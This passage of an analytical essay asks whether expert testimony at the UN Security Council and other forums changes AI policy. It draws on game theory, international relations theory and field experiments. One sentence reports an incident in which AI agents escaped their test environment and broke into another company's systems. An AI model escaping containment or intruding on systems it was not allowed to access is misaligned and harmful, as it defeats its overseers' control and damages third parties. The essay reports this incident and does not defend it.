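# Does expert testimony at international forums change AI policy?

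## What testimony is, where it is given, and what would count as an effect

On 23 September 2026, the heads of three artificial intelligence companies and the Canadian university scientist Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, addressed the United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security. Bengio said that "the dangers are real and imminent". According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, also spoke. Government representatives then gave statements.

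Scientists, company heads and campaigners now speak regularly at these meetings about AI and other new technologies. Do they change what governments say, sign and do? A sceptic would say that most of their testimony is symbolic participation, in which governments invite experts for the appearance of consultation and don't intend to let them affect the decision.

Testimony here means a statement to states by someone who does not represent one, given at a formal or semi-formal international meeting. The UN usually calls this a "briefing". The definition excludes speeches by ambassadors, even those who are scientists. It also excludes the advice a government gets at home from its own scientists and companies' private lobbying of ministers, though either may well matter more than testimony.

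### What the forums can decide

The Security Council has the strongest powers of any body that hears testimony on AI, because its decisions can bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Council can also issue a presidential statement, a weaker text that requires the agreement of all fifteen members. In October 2024 it adopted one, drafted by Switzerland, that promised more systematic attention to scientific advances, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* from the monitoring organisation Security Council Report.

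Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Most questions need a simple majority, while important ones, such as peace and security, need two thirds. No state can veto the result, but the Assembly can only recommend what states should do. It can also create new bodies, and in August 2025 it used that power to set the rules for a scientific panel on AI.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. A new protocol would legally bind the states that joined it. But the CCW works by consensus, so any participating state can block a text by objecting.

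The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 members, most of them wealthy democracies. The G7 brings together seven large advanced economies and the European Union, and has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Both make decisions by agreement among a small number of governments. On AI they have produced soft law, meaning principles, codes and declarations that governments endorse without being legally bound by them.

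These rules greatly affect how to interpret a failure. Suppose experts are so persuasive that each of 100 states has a 95% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. The text would almost always pass a majority vote, but under a consensus rule its chance would be only about 0.6% (0.95^100). Real states don't decide independently, because they follow allies and the most likely objectors are often those with the most to lose. Even so, a deadlock in the CCW is poor evidence that the experts convinced nobody. Similarly, a large majority in the Assembly may not include the few states that build the technology.

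### Four ways of taking part

Experts take part most visibly through the single briefing, a few minutes at the start of a session, usually before delegates who have brought prepared statements. The briefing often comes late in the process. When the Security Council met on counter-terrorism on 11 September 2026, briefers were expected to discuss militants' use of AI and drones. Members had already negotiated the presidential statement they planned to adopt that day. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) described those talks as reportedly tense, partly over the language on technology. A speech in the chamber could hardly have shaped that language. But experts may have advised some of the drafters beforehand, so late timing alone does not prove that an invitation was symbolic.

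Experts also speak at side events, which run alongside an official meeting and are optional for delegates. The Security Council has its own informal format, the Arria-formula meeting, in which one or more members gather the others to hear outside speakers without taking any decision. Greece, France and South Korea organised one on AI in April 2025. Open letters serve a similar purpose but are not strictly testimony, because their signatories do not speak in a meeting. Campaigners often combine letters with briefings, which makes it hard to tell which of the two caused any effect.

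Experts on an advisory panel have months or years to contribute, rather than the minutes given to a briefer. UN Secretary-General António Guterres created a 39-member advisory body on AI in 2023, for one year. The General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to last longer. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and present a report every year to a UN meeting on AI governance. Bengio was co-chair of this panel when he briefed the Security Council in 2026. The Council has no such panel of its own. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI. It adds that a dedicated new body would need more agreement among the permanent members than currently exists.

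Experts are closest to the decision when they help draft the text. The OECD, for example, convened an expert group before it adopted its AI Principles in 2019. Governments still approve the final version, but they start from text that experts helped write, and anyone with the successive drafts can check which sentences survived. A body's name doesn't show whether outside experts have this role. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts consists of state delegates, and independent scientists speak there as guests.

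### Who sends the invitation

Governments decide which experts they hear. The UN Security Council's rules allow it to invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, and in practice the country that holds the presidency that month proposes the speakers. In the transcript of the Council's September 2025 debate on AI, the president proposes that a group of participants join the meeting and continues, "There being no objection, it is so decided." If a member objects, the Council can put the invitation to a procedural vote, in which the veto does not apply.

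The Security Council's presidency rotates monthly, and holders use it to promote subjects they already care about. The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024. South Korea then made a debate on AI the "signature event" of its presidency, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and France convened the September 2026 session.

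The host also frames the problem before any expert speaks. France circulated a concept note that stressed malicious use and loss of control over advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*). A European diplomat told Reuters that the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI losing control (Ya Libnan, 2026, *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond human control*). Two company heads who had publicly discussed slowing AI development, and a scientist who has warned about loss of control, suited that aim. A host worried about jobs, or about poor countries' access to computing power, would have invited different speakers, and the ambassadors would have heard a different account of what "the experts" think.

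The briefers' nationalities probably also matter to the Chinese government when it decides how far to trust the testimony. Stanciuc, citing Reuters, reported the day before the session that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had been invited. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists four briefers, three of whom head American companies and none of whom comes from a Chinese company.

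### Five levels of effect

"Influence" can mean anything from a mention in a speech to a state's decision not to build a weapon. This section divides it into five levels, from least to most consequential. The examples below all concern AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its operators' control. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio asked for a common definition of such incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them.

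| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | What states talk about | Ministers who used to ignore AI incidents raise them in speeches |
| Wording | The language of a text | A UN resolution takes over an expert's definition of "AI incident" |
| A state's position | What a government supports | A government that opposed international reporting begins to favour it |
| An agreement | What states jointly accept | Two rival powers agree to notify each other of serious incidents |
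| A state's conduct | What a government does | One of them reports an incident that it would rather have hidden |

The levels need not be reached in order. A state can change its conduct without signing anything, and a phrase can enter a resolution because nobody cared enough to remove it. Still, the lower levels are usually easier to affect and to observe. Speeches are public and anyone can count the words in them, while a state's handling of its own military software is mostly secret.

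Attention to AI has grown. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's 2026 general debate mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. That earlier debate was in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers could have noticed the developments that followed without a briefing.

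There is dispute over how much a change of wording matters. *Aware but Unwired* argues that when phrases such as "meaningful human control" recur in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and UN reports, they help to form customary international law, which arises when states follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Certain positions then become harder to defend, and treaty language may follow. This slow route from testimony to law is plausible but very hard to test, because a believer can always say that the effect has not arrived yet. The same paper also expects the permanent members developing military AI to resist rules on it, so the states whose practice matters most may not act in line with the phrase.

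### Why an effect is hard to establish

All four briefers in September 2026 asked for some form of better reporting or disclosure of AI incidents. Three days later, China and the United States announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about such incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Taken alone, these two facts make the briefing look remarkably successful, because they suggest that it led to an agreement between the two countries that matter most.

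On 20 September, three days before the session, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents in its talks with Beijing (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*). The testimony therefore cannot have caused the proposal. It might still have made the proposal easier to accept, but showing that would require a document or a participant's account that connects the Council session to the talks.

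Showing that testimony had an effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had testified, which nobody can observe directly. In the US–China case, the existing negotiations strongly suggest that some channel was likely anyway. Experts may still have had some influence, since scientists and company heads had been issuing public warnings for weeks. The narrower question about testimony is whether speaking to the Council added anything to what they had already said elsewhere.

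The effect of testimony is harder to identify when the testimony and the policy share a cause. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives this incident as part of the background to the session. An event like that can prompt a host to call a meeting, supply the experts with their best example and push governments towards an agreement. The testimony and the agreement would then appear together even if neither affected the other.

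Selection bias is a more systematic problem. States tend to invite experts when they already plan to act. The United Kingdom announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023, before it held its Council meeting in July. It hosted the summit that November, which produced the Bletchley Declaration.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that testimony has no effect, and that 50 of 100 governments are about to regulate a technology while the other 50 are not. Of the 50 about to regulate, 45 invite experts first. Of the other 50, only 5 do. Among the governments that heard experts, 90% then regulate, compared with 10% of those that did not. The whole gap of 80 percentage points arises because governments already about to regulate were more likely to invite experts. The bias can also make testimony look less effective than it is, as when a chair calls in scientists because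 talks are stuck.

Participants' own accounts are doubtful evidence of influence, because speakers and hosts both gain by claiming it. A campaign group can show its donors that it moved a government, a company can present itself as responsible, and a host can call its meeting historic. Bengio acknowledged in his speech that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but maintained that independent experts had confirmed the dangers. Observers can also credit participants with influence before an event takes place. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, cited Chinese experts who took the firms' expected appearance as a sign of their growing role in global discussions.

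Cases in which scientists spoke and a treaty followed are also better remembered, because people write memoirs about them, mark their anniversaries and eventually study them. A side event after which nothing happened leaves little record beyond a flyer. Anyone who starts from the well-known examples will therefore overestimate how often testimony works, even if every example is genuine.

No single kind of evidence overcomes all of these obstacles. Theory cannot establish that an effect occurred, but it specifies the steps by which one would have to occur, so researchers know what to look for. Experiments with officials deal best with selection, because the researcher decides at random who receives expert evidence, so the recipients are not simply the officials who were already interested. Their weakness is that answering a survey is unlike acting as a delegate under instructions from a government.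 Systematic studies of meeting records include the forgotten meetings along with the famous ones, which corrects for selective memory, but an expert's words and a state's later words may still match because of a common cause.

Historians of nuclear and biological arms control can use open archives, which recent cases mostly lack. The archives allow process tracing, in which a historian tests a causal claim about one case by checking dates, documents and decision-makers' accounts for each link in the chain. This is the best available way to separate causes that operated at the same time, and to check a participant's claim of influence against what officials wrote in private at the time. It covers only a small number of cases, most of them studied because they were important. For AI, the confidential files are still closed, so motives are hard to establish. But the public record includes deadlocks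 as well as agreements, and it allows a comparison between experts who only addressed governments, as in the Security Council and the autonomous weapons talks, and experts who helped write the text.

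## Theories of how testimony could move a state, and why it might not

Before accepting a limit on a technology, a government has to judge whether the danger justifies the cost. A simple rule shows where testimony could enter that judgement. Suppose that a state accepts a limit if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of harm as the government sees it, L is the loss that the limit would avoid, and C is what the limit costs in money, convenience or military advantage. Let L be 100 and C be 30. A government that puts p at 0.2 expects the limit to save 20, which is less than 30, so it refuses.

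An expert then warns that the danger is real. How much this should change the government's estimate depends on how much more likely the expert was to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose the warning was twice as likely if the danger is real. The government's starting odds were 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, doubles them to 1 to 2, so p rises to 0.33. The expected saving is now 33, and the government accepts.

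If the limit costs 60, the same testimony is not enough to justify it. The government would need p to exceed 0.6, or odds better than 3 to 2, so the warning would have to be more than six times as likely if the danger were real than if it were not. Two governments can therefore hear the same speech, believe it equally and still decide differently, because one would lose more by adopting the limit. A speaker who would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real does not change p, however distinguished that speaker is.

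A limit on a weapon may avoid the loss only if a rival joins too. The condition then becomes p × q × L > C, where q is the probability that the rival joins. If p is 0.33 and C is 30 again, q has to exceed 0.9. If q is 0.25, no warning is strong enough, because even certainty about the danger gives an expected saving of only 25. A government in that position needs evidence about its rival, so an engineer who can explain how to verify compliance may be more useful to it than a scientist who describes the danger.

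Theorists disagree about which of these quantities outsiders can change. Some doubt that governments use expert evidence to make the calculation at all.

### When a government should discount a warning

Experts usually know more than the delegates they address, and they often want something from them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. A better-informed sender observes the true state of affairs and sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending them and the receiver cannot check them.

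In the version found in most textbooks and in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), both sides have quadratic preferences. The severity of a danger, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A government chooses the strictness of its rules, a, and wants it to match the danger, so its loss is (θ − a)². The speaker wants rules that are stricter by a fixed amount b, the bias, so the speaker's loss is (θ + b − a)². Both sides know b.

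Exact honesty cannot last here. If the government took every number at face value, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 who observed a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. The government would expect this and mark the report down, and the speaker would then exaggerate further. Only a coarse report can survive, in which the speaker says which of several broad ranges the danger falls into. The speaker can convey at most N distinguishable messages, where N is the largest whole number for which

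2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, two messages pass the test (0.4 is less than 1) and three fail it (1.2 is not). The boundary between "low" and "high" then falls at 0.3. A government that hears "low" sets its rules at 0.15, the middle of that range, and one that hears "high" sets them at 0.65. A speaker who observes 0.3 would like rules of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, and so has no reason to prefer either word. The speaker does better by saying "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it, and so has no incentive to lie. When b reaches 0.25, even two messages fail, so nothing the speaker says is informative. With a bias of 0.01, seven messages are possible.

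Biased testimony can still be useful. In the example with b = 0.1, testimony limited to two crude words removes 63% of the government's expected squared error. But in the model, "the danger is high" can mean anything from 0.3 to 1, so the government will not learn from this speaker whether the danger is moderate or extreme. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such coarse reporting can be stable, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

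Company executives are hard to place in this model because their bias can run in either direction. The head of an AI company may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it because a warning also advertises how powerful the product is or because strict rules would burden smaller competitors more. The basic model assumes that the listener knows the bias, b. A government that does not know even the direction of the bias will struggle to correct for it.

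Campaigners' aims are easier to identify, but that doesn't always make their testimony more informative. If an activist would demand a ban on autonomous weapons however often the weapons made targeting errors, the demand gives a government little reason to change its estimate of the error rate. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker whose preferences do not depend on the facts can be informative only when indifferent between all the messages he or she might send. Few campaigners are indifferent between calling a weapon dangerous and calling it safe, so they rarely meet this condition.

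Real meetings differ from the model in ways that can help the speaker. Executives and scientists address many governments at once, some of which want stricter rules than the speaker does and some looser. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the model to several receivers and finds that a sender who can inform each of two listeners privately can also inform both publicly. Testimony can therefore still be informative when given in an open chamber. Experts who return every year, such as members of a standing panel, also have a reputation to lose. Farrell and Rabin, two economists writing on cheap talk, suspect that people share most information through ordinary talk, without costly signals.

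Still, costs and checks greatly affect how persuasive testimony is. Suppose a company head would warn the UN with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. For a government that starts at 0.2, the warning raises p only to 0.22. Now suppose the company instead withdraws a profitable product, which it would do with probability 0.35 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. This raises the government's p from 0.2 to 0.64, enough to accept even the limit that costs 60. The cost can be informative even if it benefits no one. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, a theoretical paper, builds on an earlier finding that speakers who can visibly waste money can communicate in ways that talk alone does not allow.

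*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Silence then becomes suspicious, since a company with reassuring test results would publish them. An executive who shares results that an outside laboratory can reproduce, or a campaigner who brings weapon fragments or medical records, therefore gives governments evidence they can check, which a speech alone cannot do.

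### Experts whom governments have reason to trust

In his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argued that an epistemic community can change what a state believes its interests are. He defined such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

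The standards of evidence matter most for credibility. According to Haas, members would withdraw from the policy debate if they met facts that undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would not. What these experts say therefore depends on the evidence, so their warning changes p in the threshold example. They are not neutral, though, because the definition requires them to share a policy project, which a sceptical delegate could reasonably treat as a bias.

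On this account, influence starts with uncertainty. Leaders do not always realise how little they understand a problem, and often look for help only when a crisis hits. Experts then explain causes and consequences, rule out some options and help officials see what their country stands to gain or lose. Some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they can keep applying their ideas after the crisis. Officials also pass the ideas on to officials in other countries. A ten-minute briefing could contribute to the early steps, but most of the influence comes through advice and appointments that fall outside the definition of testimony.

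Haas developed the argument in earlier research on the Mediterranean. In 1975 the coastal states adopted an action plan against pollution under the UN Environment Programme. Several governments were wary, and Algeria's feared that environmental controls would hold back its industry. Haas argued that ecologists and marine scientists gained positions in national administrations, partly through the research and monitoring the plan supported, and that the governments they entered became the plan's stronger supporters. Algeria was among those that changed position. Haas added that several groups of natural scientists allied with the ecologists without accepting all their beliefs or aims.

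His other main case was the ozone layer. Chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy stratospheric ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported severe seasonal losses over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Haas credited atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with framing the problem and identifying specific policies. Papers in the special issue tested such claims by comparing officials' beliefs over time and by comparing countries with and without active experts.

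A critic can answer that these were easy cases. The United States had already restricted spray cans, and its largest producer of these gases had reason to prefer an international rule to a domestic one that didn't bind foreign competitors. A substitute was also within reach, so C was fairly low. The best reply is that nobody could have had an interest in limiting the gases without the science, because the public can't see them in the upper atmosphere or the damage they do there. That reply is convincing about the role of scientific knowledge, but it gives much less reason to think that statements at international meetings mattered.

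In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) criticised later research for concentrating on groups of scientists and on single case studies. It is also unclear how united the experts must be. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that the American arms control community consisted of several factions with some common ground. The receiving organisation also matters. In *Learning to Learn*, Haas and Haas developed a coding scheme for the organisational features that help turn experts' ideas into action.

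Haas conceded that decision-makers sometimes seek advice only to justify a policy they already want, and that they can blame the experts if it fails. He also conceded that how far states follow expert preferences depends strongly on the international distribution of power. One contributor, John Ikenberry, found in his study of the post-war economic settlement that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political conflicts. AI was perhaps such an area in 2018, but it no longer is.

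### Making refusal more expensive

A government can remain unconvinced by the evidence and still change position if refusing would hurt its interests. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) proposes a theory in which norms work roughly this way. A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group consider proper. In its first stage, called emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that some practice is wrong, and they need a platform to do so. A UN meeting is a good one.

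If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade follows. Other governments then join because they want to look like respectable members of international society, even if no one has persuaded them on the merits. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have joined, and that some states matter more than others. In their example, the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, about 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. In the last stage, internalisation, officials follow the norm out of habit and stop debating it.

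The theory gives testimony its largest role early on, when few governments are paying attention. It also predicts a long delay before any visible effect, so campaigners can describe any failure as the first stage. The one-third figure has a related weakness because it comes from norms that succeeded. Defenders can reply that the theory also requires support from critical states, meaning those whose refusal would defeat the norm's purpose. A campaign on autonomous weapons that won over 120 governments but none of the main producers would not meet that condition, so its failure to change the producers' conduct would not contradict the theory.

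Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a more direct form of pressure in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). When a government ignores its own citizens, they take their evidence to organisations abroad, which persuade other governments or international bodies to put pressure on the citizens' government. Keck and Sikkink called this a boomerang pattern because the pressure travels out and comes back. Under Argentina's military government of 1976 to 1983, relatives of people abducted by the security forces gave evidence to Amnesty International and to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The United States cut military aid, and abductions fell. By then the regime had also killed or driven out many of its opponents, which could also explain the decline.

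Keck and Sikkink thought that campaigns work best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people, when it is easy to say who caused the harm, and when the government they target depends on foreign aid, trade or good opinion. The killing of a civilian by an autonomous weapon is this kind of harm, but the possibility that researchers will lose control of an advanced model is a poor fit, because the victims are hypothetical and the chain of causes is long. The states that lead in AI are also among the least vulnerable to outside pressure.

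Others have questioned where the boomerang starts. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns started by international organisations that could not get a policy through an international body and then brought in local partners. Pressure could still work as the boomerang model describes, but a delegate who hears a local witness cannot assume that local people set the demand.

### Free labour for governments that already agree

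All these accounts assume that experts should talk to governments that need convincing. But lobbyists in Washington mostly spend their time with legislators who already support them, which looks irrational if they are trying to change minds or buy votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists are supplying these allies with free labour.

Hall and Deardorff reason that legislators must work to influence a bill, but have too little time and staff to do so on every issue they care about. Lobbyists specialise in relatively few issues, and can give a supportive legislator research, draft amendments or a count of likely votes. This help lets the legislator do more without changing what he or she wants. Some of the time it saves goes to other issues, as when a legislator who no longer has to write a speech works on something else. Hall and Deardorff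 compare lobbying to a matching grant because the legislator has to assign staff to work with the lobbyist, which draws effort towards the shared issue. Lobbyists therefore do best to help their strongest allies, who will contribute the most effort of their own.

The theory also explains why public-interest groups with no campaign money get access, since they bring work that officials can use. Scientists at the UN are in the same position. A small diplomatic mission may have one person covering AI along with several other subjects, and an expert who can draft a paragraph or explain a technical term saves that person days. If this kind of help is experts' main contribution, the public briefing is the least important part of their visit.

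Unlike members of Congress, diplomats work under instructions, and even a well-briefed delegate cannot depart from the position set in the capital. The argument can still apply to wording, where capitals often leave delegates some freedom. A more serious limit is that extra effort from supporters cannot remove an opponent's veto, so in a forum that works by consensus, subsidy could produce better drafts for years without producing an agreement. Hall and Deardorff allow that lobbyists sometimes try to change preferences, but think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon.

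### Listening for the sake of appearances

Governments may also value experts because consulting them looks good. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) distinguished three uses of research in public organisations. Instrumental use improves a policy, legitimising use shows that an organisation is competent and deserves its powers, and substantiating use supports a position in a dispute with opponents. Symbolic participation in international meetings is closest to legitimising use. Looking for experts to support a position the government already holds is substantiating use, and may affect the outcome by giving the government's side better arguments.

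Boswell examined the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 with the stated purpose of improving policy on immigration and asylum. She interviewed nine officials, collected questionnaires from ten, and observed three meetings. The network's study of reception systems for asylum seekers came out in May 2006, after the relevant law had taken effect. Another study, on the voluntary return of migrants, was due months after governments had discussed the subject. Few of the officials who wrote policy knew what the network did. Yet the Commission sent glossy brochures to members of the European Parliament and others to make the network more visible.

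Lateness and poor circulation could also result from ordinary incompetence. Boswell chose an organisation and a policy area where she expected symbolic use, and she called the case a "plausibility probe", so it cannot show how common the practice is. Her signs for telling the three uses apart are more useful. When officials want to learn, the research fits their tasks, decision-makers read it closely, and they have no special reason to publicise it. When officials want legitimacy, they publicise the research widely, but its link to decision-makers is loose. When they want support for a position, the research follows the lines of the dispute and they publicise it selectively. By these signs, France's choice of speakers for the Security Council in September 2026 looks like a search for support, since the speakers suited its concept note. But a host who wanted to learn about loss of control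 might have chosen the same people.

The purposes can also change. The migration network began mainly as a source of legitimacy, but Commission officials later saw that its studies could get governments used to discussing sensitive subjects. Haas similarly argued that experts called in for political reasons may move policy towards goals the leaders who called them in did not intend. An insincere invitation is therefore only weak evidence that the testimony had no effect.

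Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, went further and argued that talk can take the place of action. Public organisations face conflicting demands, and can respond by talking in line with one, deciding in line with another and acting in line with a third. In a Swedish town he studied, politicians ranked 44 possible investments before an election, put a new school at the top and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election they ranked it next to last. Of all the projects they had discussed, the town carried out only a new town hall in the following year.

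This can happen without anyone lying, because different departments can speak, decide and act separately. For example, a foreign ministry can endorse human control over weapons in Geneva while the defence ministry buys more autonomous ones. Brunsson also thought political organisations find unsolvable problems attractive, because members can discuss them endlessly and no one can demand a solution. On this view, a vivid briefing might even reduce action by giving a government an occasion to express concern.

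Generalising from Swedish municipalities to sovereign states is a large step, and critics can quote a state's public promises back to it. Brunsson accepted that outsiders sometimes demand that words and actions match, but he pointed out two ways to match them. Administrators can carry out what politicians decide, or they can plan an action and then persuade politicians to endorse it. He expected organisations to rely on the second way for complicated actions that they really want. A treaty that matches what states do may therefore record plans that their ministries already had.

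### When major powers decide

Realists, who hold that states compete for security and power with no authority above them, reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions reflect the calculations of the great powers and have no independent effect on how states behave. In the threshold example, a realist would look at C and at q, the chance that rivals join. Testimony about p matters little when a weapon offers a large advantage and no one can verify that an adversary has given it up.

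Landmines offer some support for this. China, Russia and the United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning them. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave it, citing the Russian threat. The norm against mines did not hold once going without them became riskier, even though these governments had no new evidence that mines were less harmful to civilians.

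The usual objection to realism is that states do not always know what their interests are. With a new technology, a government may not know whether speed or caution makes it safer, and Haas argued that experts have influence when governments are unsure in this way. Realists can reply that uncertainty makes rivals warier of each other, so each will keep its options open. Both arguments are reasonable, and which one holds probably depends on the technology. Realism is weakest where a weapon threatens its owner as well as the enemy, because scientists can then change a major power's view of its own interest without asking it to trust anyone.

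### Predictions at each level

The table gives each theory's prediction for the five levels of effect. None of the theorists writes about AI briefings, so the predictions are applications of their reasoning.

| Theory | Attention | Wording | A state's position | An agreement | A state's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities (Haas) | Rises, especially after a crisis | Includes the experts' account of causes | Shifts where experts gain official posts | Likely only away from major conflicts of interest | Changes through ministries and agencies |
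| Norm life cycle (Finnemore and Sikkink) | Rises early | Moral terms spread between texts | Shifts slowly, then quickly after a tipping point | Large majority, possibly without major powers | Changes late |
| Boomerang (Keck and Sikkink) | Rises around identifiable victims | Condemns a practice or a government | Shifts in states open to pressure | Possible if pressure lasts | Changes in dependent states |
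| Subsidy (Hall and Deardorff) | Supporters speak more | Supporters' drafts improve | No change among opponents | Likelier only if supporters lacked capacity | Little direct change |
| Legitimising use (Boswell) | Rises, with wide publicity | Mentions consultation | No change | No effect | No change |
| Talk in place of action (Brunsson) | Rises | Becomes stronger | Changes in public | Possible, with weak follow-up | No change, or moves the other way |
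| Realism | Irrelevant to the outcome | Changes where it costs nothing | Follows security interests | Only if it suits major powers | Follows security interests |

Changes in attention and wording are poor tests of these theories because almost all of them allow for such changes. The theories differ more on whether governments that began as opponents will change position. If they do so after hearing experts, Haas's account gains support and Hall and Deardorff's looks incomplete. If only existing supporters become more active, Hall and Deardorff's account gains support and Haas's looks incomplete. Under the cheap-talk model, governments should also respond more to experts who have little to gain, who have given something up for their position or who bring evidence that others can check.

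State conduct is the hardest test for the sceptical theories. Realists and Brunsson could explain why a state would sign a limit on a weapon it never wanted. They would find it much harder to explain why a major power, after hearing experts, would give up a weapon it values and keep to that decision while its rivals remain free to build it.

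## Experiments on whether officials act on expert evidence

Testimony works by persuasion only if officials change their minds when they receive expert evidence and then act differently. Several research teams have tested this by giving expert information to officials, usually chosen at random, and then measuring their beliefs or decisions. The officials usually learned something, and in one large study they changed policy, though the new policy was cheap and they could adopt it without anyone else's consent. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers gave AI briefings to randomly chosen diplomats and then tracked what their governments did.

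### Mayors who could decide for themselves

The best evidence that officials act on research comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, which trains and represents local governments, at its 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from a sample of 1,818, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described how researchers had tested such letters and what they found. In one trial in Peru, for example, a simple letter raised tax compliance by 10%. The other 937 mayors were not invited.

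Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials, most of them in finance departments, whether their municipality sent reminders. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised the probability of sending reminders by 10 percentage points, to about 42%. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended, so the average effect of an invitation was about 4 points. Younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to attend, but this does not bias the result because the invitations were random.

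Few experiments measure what a government did more than a year after its leader heard the evidence. Hjort and colleagues also found signs that beliefs had changed among the mayors' tax officials, so some mayors probably passed the information on. It is less clear that the research findings themselves caused the effect. Some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters existed, or the session may have made them think harder about unpaid taxes. The second explanation is less likely, because the session had no effect on another common policy, financial incentives for paying on time. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The mayors also received template letters, according to Vivalt and Coville's *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), so part of the effect may have come from practical help, as in Hall and Deardorff's theory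 of lobbying.

The main limitation is the choice of policy. The researchers picked reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. The cost C in the threshold example is therefore close to zero, so even a small change in belief can justify sending them. That would rarely be true of a limit on military AI.

Good evidence does not guarantee that governments will adopt a policy, even one that costs little. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, by DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a team specialising in small changes to government letters and messages. The trials gave officials results from their own residents, which is better evidence than most governments get. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of adoption. A much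 better predictor was whether the city had changed a message it already sent, in which case officials only had to keep the new version. Strong and weak results were not randomly assigned to cities, so other differences between the projects could contribute to the pattern. Still, it suggests that an expert who asks a government to add AI incidents to a report it already files may do better than one who asks it to build a new reporting system.

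### How far officials move towards the evidence

In an experiment separate from the mayors' session, Hjort and colleagues tested whether politicians value research, using 764 municipal officials, mainly mayors, from 579 municipalities. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, and could then buy the result of a real study with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. They offered tickets worth about $36 on average. Those who saw a result moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all.

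Whether officials weigh evidence sensibly is a harder question, because it requires a standard for comparison. Vivalt and Coville used Bayes' rule, which in their setting takes this form:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

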